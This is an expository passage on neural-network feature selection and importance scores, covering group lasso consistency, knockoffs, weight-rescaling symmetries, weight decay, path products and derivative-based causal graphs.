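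In *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, Dinh and Ho (2020) prove that a modified version of group lasso makes the right columns zero as the data accumulate, under conditions discussed below. They assume that a "true" network produced the outcomes, with random noise added, and that the researcher trains a network of the same shape. The relevant inputs are those that the true network depends on. The proof has three steps.

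In every setting of the weights that computes the true function, each relevant input's column has length at least c₀, for some fixed c₀ > 0. The two-line proof shows that none of these columns can be zero. They can't come arbitrarily close to zero either, because Dinh and Ho keep all weights within fixed bounds. A sequence of such settings in which a relevant column shrank toward zero would have a limit point within those bounds. That limit point would compute the true function with a zero column for a relevant input, which the proof rules out.

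**Group lasso shrinks irrelevant columns towards zero.** Erasing the irrelevant columns leaves the true function unchanged and lowers the penalty, so the penalty favours settings in which those columns are zero. Dinh and Ho let λ fall in proportion to n^(−1/4) as the number of observations n grows. With high probability, the length of the irrelevant columns is then at most a constant times

(log n / n)^(1/(4(ν − 1))),

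where ν describes how flat the error surface is near its lowest points. In the favourable case ν = 2, ten thousand times as much data shrinks this limit roughly tenfold, ignoring the logarithm. With ν = 6, the same increase doesn't even halve it. A column that gets closer and closer to zero may also never be exactly zero, so this step doesn't show that group lasso selects the right inputs. Dinh and Ho leave that question open.

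**Adaptive group lasso finishes the job.** The researcher trains the network again and charges each column at its own rate, which depends on the length ĉ_j that group lasso gave it in the first round:

ζ (c₁/ĉ₁^γ + c₂/ĉ₂^γ + …)

The number ζ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and γ is positive. Suppose γ = 2 and, after the first round, a relevant column has length 2 and an irrelevant one has length 0.1. The second round divides the penalty on the relevant column by 4 and multiplies the penalty on the irrelevant one by 100, so the penalty per unit of length is 400 times as large for the irrelevant column. This ratio grows without limit as n increases. Dinh and Ho prove that, with a suitable ζ, the probability of getting exactly the right set of non-zero columns approaches 1 as n grows.

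Dinh and Ho also tried both methods on 100 simulated datasets of 5,000 observations each. The true network had 50 inputs, of which 10 were relevant, and three hidden layers of 20 units each. Adaptive group lasso found exactly the 10 relevant inputs in 63 datasets, while plain group lasso did so in none.

Except on one dataset, where both methods discarded every input, group lasso kept all the relevant inputs but also kept some irrelevant ones. Adaptive group lasso reliably removed the irrelevant inputs but sometimes removed relevant ones too. In this experiment, a zero column was therefore good evidence that an input was irrelevant under group lasso, and a nonzero column was good evidence that an input was relevant under adaptive group lasso. A correct graph must have both the right arrows and the right gaps, and neither method consistently produced both, even though the data came from a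 network of exactly the right shape.

Group lasso did no better on a standard set of 506 Boston house prices with 13 predictors. It kept all 13, while adaptive group lasso kept 11. When Dinh and Ho added 13 columns of random numbers as extra predictors, group lasso did poorly at separating them from the real ones.

Luo and Halabi (2023) explain why this happens in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*. Group lasso shortens every column, including the relevant ones, and the network then uses irrelevant inputs to compensate for the lost signal. Their remedy is a penalty that stops growing once a column is long enough. One version, the minimax concave penalty, has a parameter a that sets where the penalty levels off. With a = 3 and a shrinking amount of 1, the gauge column of length 5 from the first section stays at 5, whereas group lasso would cut it to 4. Both penalties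 reduce the rainfall column of length 0.5 to zero.

Luo and Halabi also found that the zeros depend on the starting weights and the order in which penalties are applied. They simulated an outcome with 4 relevant and 16 irrelevant inputs and trained networks over a range of penalties. When they started from new random weights at each penalty, the selected inputs fluctuated from one penalty to the next. When they started with a heavy penalty and gradually reduced it, the network kept using few inputs until it suddenly took in all of them. Only gradually increasing the penalty from light to heavy gave a smooth sequence in which inputs dropped out and rarely came back. Dinh and Ho's theorem concerns the best possible solution of the training problem, and these results show that ordinary training can't be relied on to find it.

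### What the theorem leaves out

Each of Dinh and Ho's assumptions excludes cases that arise in practice. The activation functions must be analytic, meaning that each one equals a power series near every point. Two analytic functions that agree on a small region agree everywhere, so if an analytic network's output doesn't depend on an input within the range of the data, it doesn't depend on that input outside the range either.

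The sigmoid and tanh are analytic, but the widely used ReLU activation is not, because it has a corner at zero. It returns zero for a negative total and the total itself for a positive one. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, x_j − 10) therefore outputs zero when x_j is below 10 and increases with x_j above 10. If every value of x_j in the dataset is below 10, we cannot tell from any amount of such data whether the true network contains this unit.

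The weights must also stay within fixed bounds. These bounds support the first step of the proof and limit a problem that Luo and Halabi point out. A network can often make its first-layer weights smaller and its later weights larger without changing its output, which reduces the penalty without removing any inputs. Luo and Halabi instead address this by adding a penalty on the squares of all the weights in the network.

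The requirement that the true function be a network of the right shape is harder to defend, because a trained network can at best approximate a real system such as a river. The shape and the number of inputs must also stay fixed as the data grow, so the theorem doesn't cover a genetic study with 20,000 genes and 200 patients. It does allow the trained network to have more hidden units than necessary, an advance on Dinh and Ho's theorem for irreducible networks.

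Finally, the inputs must have a probability density that is positive and continuous throughout their range, so that every combination of values can occur. This excludes any input that the others determine exactly, such as a duplicate, because then we can't tell from the data which of them the outcome depends on. It also excludes yes-or-no answers and other inputs with only a few possible values, which have no density. And the observations must be independent of one another, which measurements from successive days on a river are not, so the theorem doesn't cover the cMLP or any other forecaster trained on a single time series.

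Dinh and Ho's own example of a survey shows what happens outside these limits. They applied adaptive group lasso to data on 170 couples, about half of them divorced, who had rated 54 statements about their marriage in whole numbers from 0 to 4. They repeated the procedure 100 times to allow for randomness in training. Five statements survived in more than 75 of the runs, and every other statement survived in fewer than 50. A network that used only those five then classified 98.1% of test couples correctly, compared with 97.7% for a network that used all 54. (The comparison probably flatters the five, since Dinh and Ho selected them before splitting off the test couples.)

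Many of the 49 other statements must also be related to divorce. Several, for example, are about how well people know their partner's hopes and worries, with slightly different wording. A statement's column can become zero because the network can get the same information from a similar statement, so a column of zeros does not show that the statement is uninformative about a marriage.

### The Lorenz-96 test

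Since the theorem doesn't reach time series, the evidence for the cMLP's zeros comes from experiments. The main test in *Neural Granger Causality* uses Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which 20 variables sit in a ring. Each changes according to

dx_i/dt = (x_{i+1} − x_{i−2}) x_{i−1} − x_i + F,

so it depends on itself and three neighbours. That makes 80 true links among 400 candidates, counting links from a variable to itself. The constant F controls how chaotic the system is. Tank and colleagues recorded simulated series at regular intervals, trained the networks and measured how well they recovered the links. The table gives the AUROC in percent, so guessing scores 50.

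| Method | F = 10, 250 points | F = 10, 500 | F = 10, 1,000 | F = 40, 250 points | F = 40, 500 | F = 40, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMLP | 86.6 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 89.6 | 95.5 |
| cLSTM | 81.3 | 93.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| Leave-one-out LSTM | 47.9 | 49.4 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 49.1 | 51.1 |

With 1,000 time points, the cMLP ranks a true link above a false one more than 95% of the time, even in the more chaotic system. The leave-one-out method, which withholds each series in turn and scores it by how much the error rises, does no better than guessing. Tank and colleagues suggest that the leave-one-out method fails because its networks have no penalty and overfit short records, and because the remaining series often carry the signal of the one withheld.

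These results are strong evidence for interpreting the zeros, but not the sizes of the weights, because this AUROC depends only on the order in which columns reach zero as the penalty grows. In a later example with recordings of human movement, each arrow's strength was the column norm divided by the largest norm for the same target. Nobody knows the true graph for those recordings, and the Lorenz-96 scores are not evidence that comparisons between the strengths are reliable.

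The AUROC also summarises results over the whole range of penalties, but a user who wants a single graph has to choose one penalty. In another of Tank and colleagues' experiments, on linear data with links at three lags, a λ of 0.00041 produced several false links and lags that were too long. A λ of 0.00079, less than twice as large, recovered the links correctly and the lags almost perfectly. They suggest choosing λ by cross-validation, picking the value that forecasts best on data held out from training. Dinh and Ho chose their penalties in a similar way, by test error, and group lasso still kept too many inputs.

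The form of the penalty also matters. On Lorenz-96 data with F = 20 and 750 time points, the plain group lasso scored 88.1 when the network received five lags of each series and 80.5 when it received twenty. The hierarchical penalty, which penalizes older lags more heavily, scored 95.5 with five lags and 95.2 with twenty. The system was the same in each case, so the plain penalty's extra mistakes with twenty lags came from the analyst's choice of how many lags to include.

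### Knockoffs

None of these methods estimates how many of the surviving inputs are likely to be false selections. Knockoffs, which Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced for linear models in 2015, are designed to do this. For each input x_j, the researcher generates a synthetic copy without looking at the outcome. Swapping any input with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and copies unchanged. A copy therefore has the same correlations with the other inputs as its original, but it adds no information about the outcome.

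The researcher then trains a model on the original inputs and their copies together, and scores each one. Let D_j be the score of input x_j minus the score of its copy. Suppose x_j is irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome once the other inputs are known. Then swapping x_j with its copy doesn't change the distribution of the data, but it flips the sign of D_j, so D_j is as likely to be negative as positive.

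This symmetry allows the researcher to estimate the number of mistakes. Among the irrelevant inputs, about as many will have D_j above some cut-off t as below −t. The number of inputs below −t is therefore a rough count of the false ones above t. The method selects every input with D_j ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of inputs with D_j ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with D_j ≥ t)

is no more than a chosen limit. If 40 inputs are above the cut-off and 3 are below its negative, the ratio is 4/40, or 10%. With a limit of 10%, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected is at most 10%.

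Researchers can use first-layer weights as the scores. *DeepPINK* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2018) does something similar. It adds a layer that pairs each input with its copy, then multiplies that layer's weights by a combination of the later weights to get the scores.

The guarantee holds even if the score is a poor measure of influence. It only requires that swapping an input with its copy also swaps their scores, so the training procedure must treat both alike. It still holds when an ignored input has a column norm of 7.07, because the copy of an irrelevant input is just as likely to get an inflated norm. Even scores drawn at random for each input and copy would control the error rate, but they would find very few relevant inputs, because those inputs' scores would rarely stand out from their copies' scores. So a successful selection with knockoffs is not evidence that the column norm measures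 how much an input matters, and it doesn't show which of the selected inputs matters most.

To build valid copies, the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the inputs or estimate it well, and the standard guarantee assumes independent observations. The test detects inputs that carry information about the outcome, whether or not they cause it. With enough suitable data, the hydrologist's gauge would correctly pass, because its reading helps to forecast the river even though the neighbouring stream never reaches it.

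## Why the size of a non-zero weight can mislead

Importance scores usually compare columns that are not zero, and the theorems about zero columns don't support such comparisons. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and the ReLU activation:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.01·ReLU(10x₁) + 50·ReLU(0.1x₂)

The first-layer weights are 10 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so x₁ is a hundred times as important when measured by column norm. But when both inputs are positive, the formula simplifies to 0.1x₁ + 5x₂, so adding 1 to x₂ raises the output by 5, fifty times as much as adding 1 to x₁.

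Now compare a network with different weights:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1·ReLU(0.1x₁) + 0.5·ReLU(10x₂)

This network computes exactly the same function as the previous one, including for negative inputs, but its column norms are 0.1 and 10. Ranking the inputs by column norm therefore gives the opposite order.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

The trick works because multiplying a ReLU unit's total by a positive number α multiplies its output by α:

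ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z)

We can therefore multiply every weight entering a hidden unit, and the unit's constant, by α and divide every weight leaving it by α without changing the network's function. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives this rule for networks of any depth, with a separate α for each hidden unit, so a network with 100 hidden units has 100 scales that its predictions do not determine. In the example above, α is 0.01 for the first unit and 100 for the second.

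Waxman and colleagues use this symmetry in their Lemma 2, which states that for any ReLU network and any positive number s, some other set of weights computes the same function and gives a chosen input a column norm of exactly s. They omit the condition that the original column must be non-zero, which is needed because rescaling a zero column leaves it zero. If the column has norm c, multiplying the whole first layer by s/c and dividing the next layer's weights by s/c changes the norm to s and keeps the function the same.

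That rescaling multiplies every column by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. A rescaling can reverse the ranking of two inputs only if α differs between hidden units, and even then not always. Each unit's α multiplies all its input weights equally, so it doesn't change the ratio between two inputs' weights at that unit. If one input has a larger weight than another in absolute value at every hidden unit, its column norm therefore stays larger under every rescaling.

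Suppose the hydrologist's three-input network uses ReLU. The columns were (5, 1) for the gauge, (4, 0) for temperature and (1, −1) for rainfall. Multiplying the weights into the second unit by 10 gives (5, 10), (4, 0) and (1, −10), with norms of about 11.2, 4 and 10. Rainfall now has a larger norm than temperature, because temperature had the larger weight only at the first unit. No rescaling could give rainfall or temperature a larger norm than the gauge.

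Rescaling doesn't change Garson's simplified score, because α cancels within each unit's shares, but the score can still be inaccurate. In the network at the start of this section, each input has its own hidden unit, so the score is 50% for both inputs.

Other activation functions allow rescaling too. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative totals instead of erasing them, and powers such as z², for which the outgoing weights must be divided by a power of α. It also covers batch normalisation, a common step that adjusts each unit's total to a standard spread across a batch of cases. This cancels any α applied to the incoming weights, so their scale is arbitrary even if no later weight changes. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) describes similar rescalings for recurrent networks.

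Reordering the hidden units also preserves the function, but it doesn't change the column norms. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner and Grillo, 2026) reports that reordering and rescaling are generally the only symmetries that hold for every setting of the weights, although particular deep networks can have more.

### Small weights in sigmoid networks

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this symmetry fails for the sigmoid and tanh. Doubling the total input to a sigmoid unit doesn't double its output, so no change to the later weights can compensate exactly.

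A small weight can still have a large effect, however. Lemma 1 of Waxman and colleagues states that a sigmoid network can have a column norm below any chosen positive level and a derivative above any chosen level. They measure the derivative by its L² norm, the square root of the integral of its square. A network with one input and one hidden unit is enough to show this:

f(x) = c·σ(εx)

The first-layer weight is ε and the derivative is cε·σ′(εx). Substituting u = εx gives

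∫ f′(x)² dx = c²ε ∫ σ′(u)² du = c²ε/6.

The last step uses σ′ = σ(1 − σ), which turns the integral into that of σ(1 − σ) as σ goes from 0 to 1, or 1/2 − 1/3. The derivative's L² norm is therefore c√(ε/6). However small ε is, a large enough output weight c makes this norm as large as we like. (The published proof assumes that a sigmoid's slope stays above some positive number everywhere, which is false far from zero. The example doesn't need that assumption.)

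With ε = 0.06 and c = 100, the L² norm is 10. Near x = 0, adding 1 to the input raises the output by about 1.5. Causal discovery software with the usual cut-off of 0.3 would still delete this arrow, because the column norm is only 0.06.

Waxman and colleagues concede that training may be unlikely to produce such a function. This objection is weaker against Lemma 2, which applies to any function a ReLU network has learned.

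### Units of measurement

Suppose the hydrologist records rainfall in millimetres and one of its first-layer weights is 0.02. If she switches to metres, every rainfall figure becomes a thousand times smaller, so a weight of 20 gives the same total at the hidden unit. Scaling all the rainfall weights this way leaves the forecasts identical but makes the rainfall column a thousand times as long. The gauge column doesn't change, so rainfall may move from last place to first when inputs are ranked by column length.

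If training includes a penalty, the choice of unit can even determine whether a column is zero. The previous section's simplest forecaster had one weight on the gauge reading, and that weight became zero only when λ reached 2. If we record the same readings in a unit a thousand times as large, the weight must be a thousand times as large to have the same effect. The penalty for that effect is also a thousand times as large, so the best weight is zero once λ reaches 0.002. At λ = 1, the gauge's weight is non-zero in the old unit and zero in the new one, although the gauge is equally useful for forecasting in both.

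The standard remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Millimetres and metres then give the same numbers, and each weight refers to a change of one standard deviation. This solves the problem of arbitrary units, but it makes the weights depend on how much each input varied in the dataset. For example, an alarm that is 1 on one day in a hundred and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Turning it on is a change of about ten standard deviations, so even a modest weight can produce a large response. Standardising the inputs also doesn't correct for the scale of the hidden units. Even if the two inputs at the start of this section were standardised, ranking them by weight would still give opposite orders in the two versions of the network.

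Units cause a further problem in causal graphs, where every variable is also a prediction target. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (*Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, 2022) argue that switching between metres and centimetres should not change the direction of an inferred causal link. They show that they can control the graph NOTEARS produces by changing the variables' variances, even when they can change the variances of only some variables.

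Changing a variable's unit can reverse the arrow that NOTEARS selects. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 1 and 4. NOTEARS adds up the squared errors for all the variables, and here we can ignore its other penalties. If the arrow runs from X to Y, nothing predicts X, which leaves an error of 1. X predicts 64% of the variance of Y, which leaves an error of 1.44, for a total of 2.44. With the arrow reversed, the total is 4 + 0.36 = 4.36, so the method selects X → Y. If we record X in a unit one tenth the size, its variance rises to 100. The totals become 101.44 for X → Y and 40 for Y → X, so the method selects Y → X.

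If we standardise both variables, each direction gives a total of 1.36. The units then no longer determine the direction, but this method has no other basis for picking one. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) also concludes that arrows tend to point towards variables with larger variances, and that their directions are partly random when the variances are about equal.

Rescaling the data can change which methods look best. In the simulations of *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data* (2024), most gradient-based methods beat graph-search methods, but only on the original scale. After rescaling, the ranking of most gradient-based methods changed completely.

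### Weights in later layers

On a web forum for users of SAS statistical software, rboire argued for ignoring the later layers because every input connects to all the hidden units and so only the input-layer weights can distinguish one input from another. Two SAS employees disagreed. One pointed out that completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. The other replied that a first-layer weight is only a small part of a complicated function.

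The argument is correct for a network with one hidden unit. If f(x) = v·σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are vσ′(z)w₁ and vσ′(z)w₂, where z is the sum inside σ. The later weight v and the slope σ′(z) are the same for both inputs, so the inputs' effects are in the ratio of their weights. The same is true of a larger network if one input's column of first-layer weights is a multiple of the other's.

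Otherwise, the inputs reach the output through different mixtures of hidden units, and the later weights amplify some units more than others. In the network at the start of this section, the output weights of 0.01 and 50 more than reverse the difference between the first-layer weights. Later weights can also remove a unit's effect entirely. If we add a third hidden unit to that network that receives 1,000x₁ and has an output weight of zero, the column norm of x₁ rises from 10 to about 1,000, but the function does not change.

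### Saturated and inactive hidden units

Even a unit with a large output weight may barely respond to its inputs over the range of the data. A sigmoid is nearly flat when its total is far from zero, which is called saturation. Suppose a gauge reads from 1 to 5 and feeds a sigmoid unit with a weight of 10 and no constant. The total runs from 10 to 50, and the unit's output increases by only about 0.00005. With a weight of 0.5, the total runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and the output increases by 0.30, more than 6,000 times as much.

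A ReLU unit can output zero on every training case, as the previous section's max(0, x − 10) does when every reading is below 10. The column norm for x still includes that unit's weight. Ordinary training can't remove the weight, because small changes to it don't affect the error on any training case, so it may be left over from the random starting weights.

Whether such a weight is misleading depends on what the researcher wants to know. The network's output does depend on x, in the sense that a reading of 15 would switch the unit on. But this dependence affected none of the recorded forecasts, and the training data included no case that tested it.

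### How weight decay fixes the scale

Many researchers train networks with weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of all the weights. The rescaled versions of a network compute the same function, so they have the same error, but their penalties differ. Weight decay therefore favours the versions with smaller penalties.

Let ‖w‖ be the length of the list of weights entering a ReLU unit and ‖v‖ the length of the list leaving it. Rescaling by α changes the unit's part of the penalty to

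α²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/α²,

which is smallest when α² = ‖v‖/‖w‖. The incoming and outgoing lengths are then equal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, call this the Neural Balance Theorem and prove it for every unit with an activation like ReLU, including units in convolutional networks. (For simplicity, they omit the constants.)

In the first version of this section's network, the squared weights add up to about 2,600. In the second they add up to about 101. Balancing both units reduces the sum to 10.2 and gives

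f(x₁, x₂) = 0.32·ReLU(0.32x₁) + 2.24·ReLU(2.24x₂),

with the weights rounded. The column norms now put x₂ first, which is correct. But 2.24 is only about 7 times 0.32, whereas the slopes differ by a factor of 50. Each slope is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight, and balancing makes these equal, so the column norm is the square root of the slope.

This square-root rule doesn't apply to inputs that share a hidden unit. If both inputs enter a single unit, their effects are in the same ratio as their weights, as in the forum argument. Slopes of 0.1 and 5 through one balanced unit require weights of about 0.045 and 2.24, which also differ by a factor of 50. Converting column norms into slopes therefore requires knowing which inputs share units.

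A network with both arrangements can get the order wrong even when it is perfectly balanced:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 7.07·ReLU(x₁ + 7x₂) + 2·ReLU(2x₃)

The first unit's incoming weights have length √(1² + 7²) = 7.07, equal to its outgoing weight, and the second unit's incoming and outgoing weights both have length 2. The column norm is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₃, but for positive inputs the slope is 7.07 for x₁ and 4 for x₃. The large weight on x₂ requires a large outgoing weight for balance, and that outgoing weight also multiplies x₁ because x₁ enters the same unit. Weight decay sets one scale for each hidden unit, but correcting every column norm would take a separate scale for each input.

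A penalty on the first layer alone, such as the cMLP's group lasso, doesn't balance the layers of a ReLU network because, as Luo and Halabi point out, training can lower the penalty by shifting weight to later layers.

Weight decay also takes time to balance neighbouring layers. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) studies linear networks, which have no activation functions, under idealised training with infinitely small steps. Without weight decay, any initial imbalance between neighbouring layers remains throughout training. With weight decay of strength λ, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the step size. For λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, reducing the imbalance tenfold would take about 115,000 steps.

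### Weights and derivatives in trained networks

The best evidence for using first-layer weights comes from trained networks. *Feature Saliency Measures* distinguishes two approaches to measuring importance, one based on weights and the other on derivatives, and derives relationships between them. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose a much more general connection, the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer).

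The ansatz states that two tables are proportional in a trained network. Each table has a row and a column for every input. One has the squared column norms on its diagonal, and the other has the squared derivative of the output with respect to each input, averaged over the data. The off-diagonal entries describe pairs of inputs.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on 121 classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The median correlation between the two tables was above 0.85. In networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation was 0.970 for detecting neckties and 0.998 for detecting smiles. The constructed examples above are therefore not typical of these networks.

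But in the experiments on the 121 tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues limited the influence of the starting weights. They began with first-layer weights close to zero and subtracted the starting weights before computing the table of column norms. Another of their experiments shows why these steps matter. They trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs, keeping the first layer of one frozen at its random starting values. Both networks fitted the training photographs equally well, although the unfrozen one did better on new photographs. The column norms formed a picture of glasses in the unfrozen network but not in the frozen one. A network trained from ordinary random weights can fall anywhere between these two cases.

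Photographs are also a favourable case because all pixels are measured in the same unit. A high correlation between whole tables mostly reflects their largest entries, so it may be weak evidence of which of two moderately important inputs matters more.

For balanced linear networks with L layers, Tansley and colleagues prove a version of the ansatz in which the table of weights equals the L-th root of the table of derivatives. They also show that no power makes the tables match for ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) when the inputs are spread evenly over positive and negative values. This doesn't affect the column norms, because the mismatch is in the entries for pairs of inputs. Both measures correctly treat the two inputs as equally important.

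Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive an exact equation for the column norms at the end of training with weight decay. For a single column, we can get it by the same method as the previous section's argument about cancelling weights. Let ℓ be the loss on one training case, and let the penalty be λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Stretching column j by a small percentage has the same effect on the network as stretching x_j by that percentage in every case. The average loss then changes at a rate equal to the average of x_j·∂ℓ/∂x_j, and the penalty changes at the rate λc_j². At a minimum these two rates must add up to zero, so

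c_j² = −(1/λ) × the average of x_j·∂ℓ/∂x_j.

The squared column norm is therefore proportional to how quickly the training loss would fall if x_j were slightly amplified. It doesn't measure how much the output changes. Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that the two are usually related, but also construct a dataset on which they are almost unrelated.

The dataset has four inputs, and the outcome is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. In all but about one case in 100,000, the inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). In the rare cases, each input is 0, 1 or 2 at random. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 0.02x₂, which is 0.02 in the common case. The derivative with respect to x₃ is x₄, which is zero in the common case. Averaged over all the data, the squared derivative is about 24 times as large for x₁ as for x₃.

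The weights are instead larger for x₃ and x₄, because computing x₃x₄ requires larger weights than computing a product with a coefficient of only 0.02. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden units and the activation z² for a million steps, with weight decay. The similarity between the two tables was below 0.068, on a scale where 1 means they are proportional. A rain gauge that mattered only in very rare floods could likewise have a large column norm and a tiny average derivative.

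## Derivatives and path products in place of raw weights

First-layer weights leave out whatever the later layers do to a signal. One repair is to multiply each first-layer weight by the later weights that carry its signal to the output. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, do this for every path through the network. A path starts at an input, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at the output. The path-product score of an input multiplies the absolute weights along each of its paths and adds up the results. With one hidden layer it is

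P_j = |W_1j v₁| + |W_2j v₂| + …

In a deeper network, multiplying the matrices of absolute weights gives the same total without listing every path. Tsang and colleagues took the idea from Garson's algorithm, but they don't rescale the weights into each hidden unit to sum to 100%. Their score is the same as Olden's with every weight replaced by its absolute value.

### An upper bound on the derivative

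The path product limits how steeply the output can respond to an input:

|∂f/∂x_j| ≤ P_j, for every possible input.

This holds if the activation function is never steeper than 1, which is true of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. Tsang and colleagues state the result for hidden units, but their proof also covers the inputs:

1. By the chain rule, the derivative is a sum with one term for each path. Each term is the product of the weights on the path and the slopes of the activation functions along it.
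2. No slope is larger than 1 in size, so leaving the slopes out can't make any term smaller in size.
3. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms.

The sigmoid's slope is never above 1/4, so in a sigmoid network we can divide the bound by 4 for each hidden layer.

The previous section began with two ReLU networks that computed the same function but whose column norms ranked the inputs in opposite orders. The score ranks the inputs the same way in both networks, because the path products are 0.1 and 5 in each. These are also the slopes for positive inputs. Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies one weight on each path through it by α and divides the next by α, so the product stays the same. A unit with an output weight of zero adds nothing to the score, however large its first-layer weights are.

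A small path product therefore limits how much an input can affect the output. If P_j is 0.1, changing x_j by 5 can't change the output by more than 0.5, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A large path product doesn't show that an input has a large effect, because step 3 ignores cancellation. In the network whose two identical units cancelled, the gauge has a path product of 10 (2.5 after the sigmoid correction), but its derivative is zero everywhere.

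Tsang and colleagues give a milder case, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The function equals z, so its slope in x₁ is w₁. The path product is 2|w₁| because it includes both units, although only one is active at a time.

Cancellation can also put the inputs in the wrong order. Take the hydrologist's three-input network, with ReLU activations. Its slopes depend on which of the two hidden units are active:

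| | Gauge | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with only unit 1 active | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Slope with only unit 2 active | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Slope with both active | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Path product | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The gauge has the largest path product, but its slope is never more than 5 in size, while rainfall's reaches 6.

The bound usually gets looser with depth. Three hidden layers of 20 units give each input 8,000 paths to the output. Suppose all the weights have the same size and random signs, and the activation function is a straight line with slope 1. The path product then adds 8,000 equal terms. In the true derivative, most of these terms cancel, typically leaving a total about as large as √8,000, or 89, of them. The bound is therefore about 90 times too high, and it is the same for every input even though the true derivatives differ.

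Tsang and colleagues used path products to find interactions, which are groups of two or more inputs whose joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. At each first-layer unit, they scored a group using its weights into that unit and the unit's path product to the output. On simulated functions with known interactions, the ranking of pairs had an average AUROC of about 0.94. These networks had 100,000 training cases and a penalty on their weights, which probably removed many of the paths that would otherwise cancel each other. The test supports using path products to find interactions in such networks, but it did not rank single inputs.

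### The root-mean-square derivative

The other repair is to compute the derivative itself at each case in the data and average its square:

D_j = √(average of (∂f/∂x_j)²)

Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. For f(x) = x² with data spread evenly around zero, the average slope is zero even though the output depends on x.

D_j depends only on the data and the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function leaves D_j the same. Weights whose effects cancel contribute nothing to D_j, and neither does a unit that is inactive on every case.

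Calculating the derivatives requires data, unlike calculating the column norm or the path product. Standard software finds the derivatives of one output with respect to all the inputs in a single backward pass, so the computation is modest for one output but grows with the number of outputs.

Like the column norm, the root-mean-square derivative depends on the inputs' units. *Geometry-aware neural causal discovery for large-scale spatiotemporal systems* standardises every series before training for a similar reason. It warns that differences in sampling rate, noise and measurement scale can bias the strengths of its links.

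### Causal graphs built from derivatives

Waxman and colleagues modified DAGMA, the method that forbids loops with a log-determinant, to fill the adjacency matrix with root-mean-square derivatives instead of column norms. They also replaced the penalty on first-layer weights with one on the average absolute derivative. Their version, DAGMA-DCE, is named after the differential causal effect, which is the derivative of a variable's structural equation with respect to one of its direct causes.

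NOTEARS-MLP and DAGMA also start from derivatives in theory, but they integrate the squared derivative over all possible inputs, which gives infinity for any straight line with nonzero slope. Averaging over the data avoids this problem and ignores the network's behaviour at values that almost never occur. In a linear model, D_j is the size of the coefficient.

This made a linear model a natural first test. Waxman and colleagues simulated 10 variables with about 20 links and drew coefficients with magnitudes between 0.5 and 2. They fitted small neural networks, as if they didn't know the system was linear. For DAGMA, they tried five penalty strengths and kept the one whose column norms came closest to the true coefficients. DAGMA recovered the graph with one wrong link, but its column norms didn't match the coefficients. Some were too high and others too low, with no obvious pattern. DAGMA-DCE,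 with its penalty set to zero and no tuning, recovered the graph perfectly and matched the coefficients closely.

The comparison was set up in DAGMA's favor, but it used only one simulated graph and compared two networks that were trained differently. Waxman and colleagues don't report the derivatives of DAGMA's own trained network, which would have shown whether it had learned the right coefficients even though the column norms didn't reflect them.

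They also ran both methods on larger simulations of two kinds. In one, each cause had its own random smooth curve, drawn from a Gaussian process (a standard way of generating such curves), and the effects added up. In the other, a random neural network produced each variable. They compared the link strengths from the two methods by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated:

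| Data | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian processes | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Random neural networks | 0.74 | 0.55 |

A Kendall correlation of 0.40 means that, ignoring ties, the methods rank 70% of pairs of links in the same order and 30% in opposite orders.

These correlations between column norms and derivatives come from separately trained models with different penalties and training lengths. Even the same method can give different strengths when it starts from different random weights. The correlations therefore reflect differences between the models as well as between the scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

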